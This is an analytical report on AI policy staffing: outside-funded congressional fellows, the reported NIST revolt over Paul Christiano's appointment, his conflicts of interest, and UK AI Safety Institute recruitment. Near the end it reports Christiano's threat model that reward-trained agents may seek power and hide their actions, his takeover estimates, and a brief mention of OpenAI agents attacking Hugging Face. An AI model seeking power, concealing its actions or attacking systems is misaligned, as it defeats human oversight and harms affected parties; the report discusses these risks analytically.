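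They also found that the effect begins in the quarter when an aide arrives and disappears in the quarter when the aide leaves. This suggests that aides matter mainly through the work they do, which Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as donated labour would predict. It also means a year is long enough for an aide to make a difference. Ordinary aides spend just over two years in Congress on average and hold each job title for 1.3 years, so a fellow's 12-month stay is less unusual than it sounds.

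However, most aides contribute almost nothing to the number of bills, because they answer letters, deal with the press or run the office. A minority of very productive aides accounts for much of the effect. The staff share also falls to between 20% and 25% for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, where committee staff and party leaders have more influence. A fellow in a member's office could therefore have considerable influence over which AI bills are introduced, but much less over which advance.

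Kao and Ji found that aides in the same office can largely substitute for one another, and that a strong team adds most when it works for an effective member. A sponsor that wanted the most legislation for its money would therefore place fellows with members who were already good at passing bills. The senators leading on AI legislation in 2023, several of whom had fellows, would have been sensible choices.

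Kao and Ji found that members account for about 70% of the ideological difference between offices on the usual left–right scale, and that aides, if anything, pull the more extreme members of each party towards the middle. On a second scale, which captures less partisan disagreements, aides account for about 80% of the difference. AI has often divided politicians within parties, as when Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote a licensing plan together, so aides may have more influence on it. But Kao and Ji did not study AI bills, and they assumed that whoever contributes most to producing a bill also controls its ideological content, which would not be true of an aide who drafts a bill exactly as instructed.

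These results do not apply directly to fellows. The records list only people on the House payroll, so they omit a fellow paid by Horizon, and the model would attribute that fellow's work to the member or to colleagues on the payroll. The estimate for each aide also includes help from outsiders who follow that aide from job to job, such as a lobbyist who supplies draft bills. For a fellow, that help might come from a think tank or other fellows, and measuring it would be the main purpose of a study.

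The aides who changed offices were also experienced, with careers about twice as long as those of aides who stayed. According to Kao and Ji, earlier research found that experienced aides helped new members and committee chairs but not the average member. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a positive correlation between the combined experience of a member's staff and the member's effectiveness. In all this work, experience means years spent in Congress, but many AI fellows have never worked in politics. None of these studies measures the value of technical knowledge, such as an engineer's understanding of how to test a model.

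### Outside contacts, donations and the next job

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) examines how outsiders affect what aides believe. In August 2016, the researchers surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually turn incoming information into a recommendation. They asked the aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district or state.

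Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides made larger errors if their own opinions differed from their constituents' or if they had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups. The contact may have caused the errors, or aides who already saw the public as conservative may have preferred to talk to businesses and conservative groups.

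Two experiments in the survey give better evidence of cause. In one, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary residents. The other was a list experiment, a method for studying subjects people might lie about. Researchers ask people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, and give some people a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average answers shows what share of people the extra statement applies to. By this method, about 45% of the aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution.

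The 45% figure must be imprecise, since only 101 aides from 91 offices took part, a response rate of 9.6%. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure whether any change of opinion affected policy. A foundation's grant to a fellowship also differs from a campaign contribution because it does not help the member win re-election. The finding about contact is more relevant, because a fellow sits in the office every day and can explain what safety researchers think far more often than a lobbyist can. If aides give too much weight to the people they hear from most, they probably do so with fellows as well as businesses. Aides' errors were also linked to their own opinions, so a fellow who worries about catastrophe may wrongly assume that voters do too.

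The prospect of another job can also influence an aide. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You 2019) compared congressional aides who later became lobbyists with those who did not. Members who employed future lobbyists produced more legislation, especially in the aides' last term before leaving. These members also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects on which lobbying firms have the most clients, and gave those firms more access. Shepherd and You attribute this to aides showing future employers what they could do.

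More capable aides may be more likely to get lobbying jobs, which would explain some of the extra legislation but not so easily the timing or the choice of subjects. Of the research on permanent staff, this finding applies most directly to fellows, because a fellow on a 12-month appointment is always close to leaving. But most TechCongress graduates go into public service or nonprofits, so many fellows will want to impress an agency or a think tank rather than a lobbying firm. Some of those think tanks share donors with the fellowship. Researchers could test whether fellows' work shifts towards the interests of their next employer during their last few months.

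Former aides who become lobbyists are valuable to clients partly because they know their old boss. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) matched lobbying disclosures to the careers of former aides to measure what happened when a senator left office. Lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue on average. The loss was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been powerful. A senator's departure doesn't reduce a lobbyist's knowledge of policy, so the drop must reflect the lost connection.

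The same result means that lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which could be due to their expertise, their other contacts or both. Revenue also measures what clients would pay for access, and they may have overestimated what it could achieve. A fellow who spends one year with a senator probably forms a weaker tie than an aide who stayed for ten. But a programme that places people every year builds up alumni who know many offices, so it does not lose all its connections when one senator retires.

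### Why the effect of AI fellows is hard to detect

LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains that researchers can seldom isolate the effect of congressional staff because cuts usually hit a whole chamber at once, leaving no unaffected offices for comparison. An exception came in 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members who pooled their office funds to hire shared staff. The members who had led these groups lost more help than their colleagues, and comparing them over time suggested that the loss made them less effective.

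Fellowships provide the variation that is usually missing, because some offices get a fellow and others do not. The problem is numbers. In Kao and Ji's main model, an office's output varies by about 10 bills a quarter for reasons that neither the member nor the staff explains. Suppose a researcher compared the four quarters before a fellow arrived with the four quarters of the fellowship, in each of the 15 congressional offices where the Washington Examiner counted Horizon fellows. The standard error of the average change would be roughly:

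10.2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ÷ √15 ≈ 1.9 bills a quarter

The margin of error would be nearly four bills either way. Kao and Ji estimate that the average aide adds 1.4 bills, so a Horizon fellow could be several times as useful as that and still not have a detectable effect on the totals. With TechCongress's 140 fellows, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 bills, just small enough to detect an average aide's effect. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each quarter is independent of the last and that Senate offices vary as House offices do.

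Counting only AI bills and hearings would remove most of the noise, since few offices produce many of either. The comparison would still be biased, because offices already interested in AI are the most likely to want a fellow. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so Horizon may have the data to address this by identifying the offices whose offers a fellow turned down.

### The evidence that Congress lacks expertise

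Supporters of placing fellows in Congress argue that it has too few people who understand AI and that companies fill the gap. This argument doesn't depend on proving that fellows change votes. Staffing figures support the first claim. Members' personal staffs grew fivefold between the end of the Second World War and the 1970s. According to Montgomery and Nyhan, the staff cuts of the 1990s fell mainly on committees, while personal staffs stayed about the same size. Members rewrite bills in detail in committee, so the cuts fell where specialist knowledge is most useful.

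Personal offices have little room for specialists. In Kao and Ji's data, the average House office has 13 aides, and about a quarter of aides do legislative work, so roughly three people have to cover all the subjects Congress handles. Average pay is just under $45,000 a year. More productive aides also leave Congress sooner.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own body of technical experts. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some were quick responses, while others took much longer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Congress closed the office in 1995 as part of the push for smaller government under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The closure removed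 a source of advice that no company paid for. It is harder to establish whether laws on technology became worse as a result, because so much else about Congress changed at the same time.

Demand for such advice has grown. Transformer reports that by the summer of 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. These bills show how widely state politicians have taken up the subject, but they are weak evidence of the workload in Washington. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, is a better indication. It runs to almost 270 pages, and any office that wants to respond to it needs someone who can follow the technical sections.

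In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, according to Transformer, which drew on the companies' disclosures. The combined $48.5 million would pay for more than 320 fellows at Horizon's rate of about $150,000 each. But the totals cover everything the companies lobby on, including privacy and competition law, and Meta and Google were among the biggest spenders in technology well before Congress took up AI. The totals also exclude advertising and gifts to think tanks. The figures show that the companies can afford to brief any office that will listen, but they don't measure how often those briefings are the only technical advice an aide gets.

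Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues' findings make it plausible that aides who rely on companies for information absorb the companies' view. But none of these studies tests whether an aide who also has an independent expert to consult ends up with a more accurate view, and this is the weakest part of the expertise argument.

### Other ways to supply it

Congress has at least four ways to get more technical advice, and each leaves it dependent on someone different.

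| Source of expertise | Cost | Speed | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-paid fellow | About $150,000 a year, paid by the sponsor | About a year from application to start | The programme, its donors and the fellow's next employer |
| Permanent technical aide | Similar, if Congress matched a fellow's pay | Months, once an office has the money | The member, and the aide's next employer |
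| Legislative support agency | $22 million a year for the OTA when it closed; perhaps $100 million for a successor | Years to set up | The legislators who control its budget |
| Training for existing aides | Low, since aides already draw a salary | Weeks or months | Whoever chooses the teachers |

Fellows are the easiest for Congress to accept because they cost it nothing. At Horizon's rate, one permanent technologist for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $80 million a year, less than the $100 million that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the political right, estimates for a modern OTA. The obstacle is that a House member can employ at most 18 full-time aides from a fixed budget, and one technologist on a fellow's pay would cost as much as three average aides. A technologist hired by a committee could serve many members, which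 would be a better use of the money.

A public salary would end the sponsor's role, but it would not guarantee loyalty to Congress. A committee engineer who hopes to join OpenAI has the same reason to impress a future employer as the aides Shepherd and You studied. If permanent technologists left as quickly as other aides, Congress would also have to replace them about every two years.

An agency protects legislators from the influence of a single sponsor better than a fellowship does. The OTA answered to legislators from both parties, and other people could read and criticise its reports, which is rarely possible with a fellow's memo. But a hostile majority could easily close it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to do some of the same work, and the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100.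 Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. Such bodies can work quickly once they exist. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, which produced a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT. But a fellow in the office is better suited than an agency to helping an aide rewrite a clause the night before a committee meets.

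Training is the quickest option. FAI runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration while they keep their jobs. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's work on AI policy, says that aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI, and that the shortage is worst among conservatives. He has an interest in saying so, since FAI offers the training. No outsider pays the participants' salaries, but FAI decides what they study. It also co-sponsors a related programme for senior officials that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. An aide who also covers trade and telecommunications will not become a specialist this way, but a little training may be enough to recognise when a company's briefing has left something out.

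Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, particularly when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. He says Congress has the constitutional power to fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, but does not seem to want to. According to Transformer, this is because voters often assume Congress is already overstaffed, so few politicians are willing to argue for more staff. While that remains true, donors will have considerable influence over how many AI specialists work in Congress.

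## The reported staff revolt over Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the US institute as head of AI safety in 2024. He was a federal employee, unlike placed fellows, whose salaries donors pay. His appointment still caused one of the best-known disputes over members of the AI safety community in government. A news report claimed that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over it. The evidence for that claim is thin, and the report missed a more serious problem, Christiano's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

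### From the House letter to OpenAI's board

Members of Congress were already uneasy about the institute. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST director Laurie Locascio (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). The signers included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

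Members of Congress from both parties wrote a letter raising concerns about NIST's plans to fund outside research on AI safety. Politico reported that they criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for the grants. The technology news site VentureBeat connected the complaint with a possible grant to RAND, whose staff had advised the White House on President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter is good evidence that members of both parties wanted NIST to choose its partners openly, but it concerned grants, so it does not show that anyone in Congress objected to Christiano.

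In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists were threatening to resign because they expected the institute to appoint Paul Christiano. On 16 April, NIST announced that the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had named him head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities relevant to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

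Christiano kept working for the institute under President Trump. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, says he worked on testing frontier models under both administrations. By September 2026 his title was senior technical adviser. He joined the Foundation's board on 9 September and kept his government post.

News outlets reported this last step inconsistently. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he left the institute for another Commerce Department office, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the charity and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is still an adviser at the institute and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation made the appointment, so it is the better source on both points.

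### What VentureBeat's sources claimed

VentureBeat attributed the threats to at least two anonymous people who it said had "direct knowledge of the situation", but it did not say where they worked. Effective altruists discussing the article online argued that the sources probably did not work at NIST, because a reporter with two NIST employees as sources would have said so. Others replied that employees might ask a reporter not to name their employer, for fear that managers would trace the leak. Both arguments are reasonable, and a NIST scientist, a Commerce Department official or a congressional aide could have had direct knowledge, so the sources' employer remains unknown.

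The number of people who threatened to resign is also unclear. NIST has thousands of employees, and "staff members and scientists" would be accurate even if only a handful had complained. The two sources would be much weaker evidence of a revolt than they appear if they were themselves the people threatening to leave, or if both had heard about the threats from the same colleague.

A resignation threat made before an appointment may also be an attempt to prevent it, and people who make such threats often stay. VentureBeat named nobody who had resigned. Ars Technica returned to the story after the April announcement, and Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes its article at length. The quoted text still refers to rumours and alleged threats, identifies nobody who left, and relies on VentureBeat's two sources, so it doesn't confirm the original claim.

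Only one of VentureBeat's sources claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The source did not identify a step that officials had skipped or say how long such an appointment normally takes. Employers often keep a candidate's name private until they have decided, so the secrecy is weak evidence of anything improper. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wrote on X that the executive order's "aggressive timelines" required quick hiring, which could explain the speed. Officials may still have skipped checks, and only the hiring records could show whether they did.

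The April announcement partly confirmed VentureBeat's unattributed claim that the appointment "was said to come directly from" Raimondo. According to the Commerce Department, she named Christiano and four others, saying "we've selected these individuals". She was therefore at least formally responsible for the choice. The announcement does not show that choosing him was her idea or that she overruled NIST's scientists. Locascio welcomed all five appointees in the same announcement, but an agency director would be very unlikely to use a press release to criticise the Secretary she worked for.

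Finally, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees feared Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity, but it did not quote any of them. Christiano has described a disaster that could kill people alive now, which people can worry about without being longtermists, though a tester who cared mainly about distant centuries might well neglect present harms. The objection would have been stronger if it had concerned his forecasts of that disaster, which people with ordinary moral views could accept or reject.

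Kaushik was the only person the article quoted by name about the appointment. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work that the executive order required on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and he defended the speed of the hiring. He also said he understood why NIST scientists were apprehensive, because the agency was trying to build tests for hypothetical risks, which nobody had done before. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists. Kaushik had some connection to the wider network himself, since Horizon has given money to his employer.

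VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, for comment, but published the article without their replies. The report is reasonable evidence that some people with inside knowledge disliked the appointment enough to contact a journalist, but it doesn't show that NIST's staff as a whole opposed it.

### His record as a researcher

Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, which worked on making models do what people intend. He did pioneering work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers train a second model on those choices to predict how much people would like any answer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

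He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He also started a project in which outsiders tested frontier models, which became part of METR, the evaluator that later investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. This was the experience the institute most needed, because the post involved testing models that the government had not built, and he had set up one of the first groups to test models built by others.

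Kaushik's phrase "extremely qualified" is too broad, though. Christiano's NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), lists a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and a mathematics degree from MIT. He knows how to find out what a model can do, but judging whether instructions for growing a virus would work takes a biologist. His record qualified him to lead tests for biological or nuclear dangers with the help of specialists.

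The rest of the leadership team had other backgrounds. According to the Commerce Department, Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed government research programmes. Mark Latonero, who led international work, specialised in the social effects of technology. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to bring in the views of civil society groups. Raimondo had not filled the leadership with people from one movement, though critics who feared that the institute would ignore present harms could reasonably worry about what its tests would cover.

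### His ties to the companies

Christiano had worked for about four years at OpenAI, whose models he would now help test, but by April 2024 he had been gone for more than three years. In the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, his 2026 announcement as posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, he wrote that he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still held none. If so, he could not have profited from shares by giving OpenAI a favourable result.

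He also confirmed there that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff. A commenter said it barred signers from disparaging the company and from interfering in its relations with employees, suppliers and investors. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that description. Such a promise could make an official cautious in public, though it would not necessarily keep him from writing a harsh test report for colleagues. Other officials needed to know about the agreement before they relied on Christiano to assess OpenAI.

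More recently, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes a note from Anthropic that he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job. He was therefore still a trustee in March, when VentureBeat reported the complaints about his moral philosophy. The article mentions Anthropic's ties to effective altruism but not his seat on the trust.

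The seat carried little financial interest. The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes their financial claim as very small. The responsibility mattered more, because someone who had helped to oversee Anthropic would have a reason to believe that it was well run, and a bad test result would reflect on his own judgement. This gave his opponents at NIST a much better argument that the institute's objectivity was under threat than his views on future generations did.

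Christiano was also a friend of Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. The two shared a home in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News, which was partly relaying a report in the Financial Times. Financial News adds that they were colleagues at OpenAI at the time, but Christiano started there only in 2017, so one of the dates must be imprecise. James Kwak argues in his account of cultural capture that a relationship like this would make an official more willing to trust a company's explanations.

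Federal ethics rules still covered Christiano's tie to the Trust after he resigned from it. An employee who was an organisation's trustee within the past year should normally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. This applied to Anthropic until April 2025, but not to OpenAI, because his ties there were more than a year old. NIST's announcement and Christiano's staff page contain no recusal terms, so they don't show whether he worked on tests of Anthropic's models in his first year. Publishing the terms would have answered the most reasonable objection to his appointment.

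The OpenAI Foundation states that under the terms of his new role, he will recuse himself at the institute from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Including other companies' models makes sense because a damaging report on a model from Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so its directors are responsible for an asset that government decisions can affect.

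The recusal removes Christiano from the tests he was hired to design, but it is less clear what other work he can still do. If the institute drafts voluntary guidelines for every frontier developer, OpenAI would have to decide whether to follow them, but an official might not count them as an OpenAI matter. The most cautious interpretation would keep him out of that work too, which would leave him with little to do as a senior technical adviser.

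Financial News treated the appointment as part of a pattern in which AI companies recruit officials and may gain influence over regulation. Its other examples include Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026. Like the congressional aides who later became lobbyists, officials may shape their last months of work in government to attract an employer. The appointment shows only that Christiano had an opportunity to do this. To show that he did, a critic would need to find that he treated OpenAI's models more leniently than others, or that his advice changed as the appointment approached.

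Christiano now sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, according to a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that a LessWrong commenter quoted. The US institute has no such power. Other commenters doubted that the committee would use it. Still, a researcher who wanted to stop a dangerous model could sensibly prefer the committee to the institute, so the move can be explained without a commercial motive.

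Some of the harshest criticism of the move came from within the AI safety community. In the LessWrong discussion, one researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that AI companies had captured much of the field of AI safety. This critic took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to speak honestly about those companies, and gave up membership of Constellation, a group that Christiano's thinking had influenced. Others defended him, saying some thoughtful people should work inside powerful institutions and accept that they can say less in public. Judging from the replies, Christiano had told readers that he had softened his statement because he was now a director.

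Christiano has thus been accused of capture by both a movement and a company. In 2024, according to VentureBeat, NIST employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. In 2026, his critics feared that a company had gotten him to keep quiet about risks he believed in. The softened statement is evidence for the second fear, but only about how he speaks in public. He still wrote in it that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which is not what a company would choose to hear from a new director.

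### What his estimates of catastrophe mean

Much of the hostility to his appointment came from a prediction that Ars Technica said he was known for, a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom". He had given two different estimates on the podcast Bankless in 2023, as Slashdot's extract shows. He said there was a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" in which humans die, and that the overall chance of doom might rise towards 50-50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level".

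The 50% figure therefore assumes that someone has already built AI as capable as a human. It does not cover the years before that happens, if it ever does. Christiano also seems to have been counting disasters other than a takeover, since he said "overall". If both figures start from the same point, those other disasters account for 30 to 40 percentage points. A reader who saw only the headline number could easily think he saw a 50% chance of machines killing everyone, which is several times his actual estimate for a takeover.

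When Christiano joined the Foundation's board, he gave new estimates of the risk that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

| Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% (2023) | AI takeover in which humans die | None stated in the quoted passage |
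| Up to about 50% (2023) | "Doom" from any cause he counted | Shortly after AI reaches human level |
| 4% (2026) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year |
| 15% (2026) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years |

It would be a mistake to conclude that he became more optimistic because 15% is less than 50%. The new figures cover a short period and include the possibility that AI does not advance fast enough to cause the disaster. They also imply that the danger grows. If the risk stayed at 4% each year, the total over three years would be:

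1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 6% a year. But Christiano warned against treating the numbers as this precise. He described them as a way to state his subjective beliefs and give a rough idea of the size of the problem, and said they were not based on a model.

His reasoning has two main steps. The first is that AI might soon do AI research without human help, so that each improvement produces more and better automated researchers. He thought this could lead to superintelligent systems within six months of full automation, but that full automation might take several months to several years. The second is that developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. A sceptic can reject the forecast at either step, for example by arguing that a shortage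 of computing power would slow the automated researchers.

### Whether a worried researcher can test models fairly

Some critics thought that appointing an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific speculation at NIST, Ars Technica reported. They had a point about the forecast of a 50% chance of doom, because nobody can check it by repeating an experiment and NIST's reputation depends on measurements that people can check. But Christiano's job was to test what existing models could do, and the results of such tests need not depend on what the tester expects to happen in ten years.

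Suppose the institute gives a model 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 60 correctly, while trained virologists usually answer 50. Someone who fears catastrophe and someone who thinks the fear is absurd should both record a score of 60 if the institute fixed the questions, the marking rules and the number of attempts in advance. A second team could repeat the test and find any mistake.

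The tester's beliefs can affect the result in subtler ways. A model may fail at a task because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software. A worried tester will probably keep trying, while a relaxed one may stop after the first failure and report that the model is safe. The worried tester is more useful, because the institute wants to know what a determined criminal could get the model to do. But the scores are comparable only if testers make the same effort with every company's models, and a tester who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals might not treat them all equally.

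Beliefs have more influence on how results are interpreted. A score of 60 does not show how many more people could make a weapon, since answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. If officials set the danger threshold after seeing the result, someone who expects disaster can set it low and someone who wants to help the industry can set it high. Setting it beforehand, with people who disagree about the risk, would limit both biases.

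NIST scientists had a good reason to worry about this even if they had no opinion of effective altruism. VentureBeat noted that one of the agency's strengths is "rigorous traceability", the practice of linking a measurement through a chain of checks to an agreed standard. A laboratory can test its scales with a weight of known mass, but nobody has a reference AI model with a known level of danger. AI tests therefore cannot yet meet the standard these scientists expect of their other work, regardless of who heads AI safety.

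Secrecy makes outside checks harder. The institute cannot publish its best test questions about weapons, and it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. University researchers may be unable to repeat the work, so a team that could would usually have to come from another government body, such as the UK institute. In practice only a few people can check the method, though in principle anyone can, and many of those few come from the same community as Christiano.

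A rule against officials with high estimates of AI's danger would also need to cover those with low ones. An official who was sure that AI posed no serious danger would hold just as strong a belief, and would have a reason to stop looking for danger too soon. Excluding both would leave people with moderate opinions or none, and most people who know how to test frontier models have some opinion about them.

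Beliefs matter most in choosing what to test. Someone who expects an AI takeover may want to test for deception and self-copying before discrimination in hiring. In Christiano's case, the president had already ordered work on weapons, and Raimondo's department wrote the focus on national security into his job. He did not narrow the institute's agenda by accepting that job, although RAND staff with ties to the same community had helped draft the president's order.

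## Recruitment from AI companies into the UK institute, and its published work

In 2023, before Paul Christiano joined the US institute, he sat on the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute that November. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, issued progress reports naming his senior recruits and their former employers. Many of the recruits came from AI companies or the AI safety community.

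### Where the first researchers came from

When Hogarth took over in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had hired people from two commercial developers, Microsoft and DeepMind, and from three safety research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce did not say how many came from each, so the share of the team that had worked for companies cannot be calculated from its list.

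Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) put it at 168 in January and said the institute had hired 23 technical researchers. If the total covers only those 23, they averaged more than seven years each. Google built the first transformer in 2017, so the count probably includes earlier work in machine learning. The measure favoured recruits from companies, because companies were building most of the frontier models, and it excluded experience in other fields, such as testing aircraft software.

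Hogarth named six senior research recruits, two of whom came straight from frontier developers: Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield came from Oxford, David Krueger from Cambridge and Rumman Chowdhury from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. By February 2024 Krueger was returning to academia and AI safety advocacy, and Chowdhury was no longer going to serve as a research director, which left Leung and Irving as two of the remaining four. The group is too small to represent the whole staff, but its members had more say than most over the institute's research.

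Irving had worked at all the companies most important to the field at the time except Anthropic. He co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems, led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and then ran Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. He is best known for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than people, in which two systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. In July 2023, one potential candidate had told Hogarth that the taskforce might never recruit someone like Irving.

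Leung's background is more relevant to the charge that companies shape the rules. At OpenAI she led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, with a focus on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future models. This made her an excellent recruit for a government that wanted to know how a developer thinks about regulation. She might also have brought OpenAI's assumptions about which rules were workable, but the institute's published reports do not show whether she did.

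The taskforce also relied on outside partners, including ARC Evals, the testing project that Christiano had started and that became METR. Another was Jeff Alstott's team at RAND, whose recommendations to the US Senate closely matched President Biden's executive order on AI. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits, a security firm that was also a partner, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. A small group of specialists was therefore advising both the British and American governments in the autumn of 2023. Peter Haas's theory of expert communities would predict this overlap, though a severe shortage of specialists would also produce it.

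### Pay and budget

Hogarth said the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute still pays less than the private sector but has recruited top technical people.

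Many recruits must have given up a lot of money, given what hedge funds and AI companies offer new PhDs, so they are unlikely to have joined for immediate gain. They could still expect a later reward, because two years of testing several companies' best models would make them valuable to any of those companies.

The taskforce began with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Associated Press's comparison with the US institute implies that the UK institute's annual budget in 2026 was about $80 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the government's autumn 2026 Budget provided another £120 million, but does not give the number of years the money covers.

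techUK, which lobbies for technology companies, had asked the government for this increase. It values the institute as a source of technical expertise and British influence abroad. A critic might suspect that companies want a generously funded tester because they expect it to be lenient. But companies that expected fair and competent tests would have reason to support the funding too, so the request does little to settle the matter.

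### Hogarth's investments and the rules for staff

Hogarth had a conflict of interest when he became chair, because he owned shares in companies that his team might examine. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four: Anthropic, the safety company Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera, and Stability AI, which develops image generators. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from those in Stability AI.

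The department based the sale price on what the shares were worth in June 2023, when he took the job. If a stake was worth £100,000 then and £500,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. Any increase in value would have gone to the buyers, so he had no financial reason to help Anthropic even before the sale. The declaration does not name the buyers or say when the sales took place.

Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. That judgement is surprising, since the taskforce listed Faculty as a partner in October 2023. Hogarth had separately agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. This gave some protection, but not every decision about a partner involves procurement.

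He remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, while he chaired the institute. He agreed not to take part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and not to share confidential information from his government work. Colleagues can check the first promise fairly easily, but the second depends much more on trust, because a venture capitalist cannot forget what he knows about AI progress when assessing a start-up.

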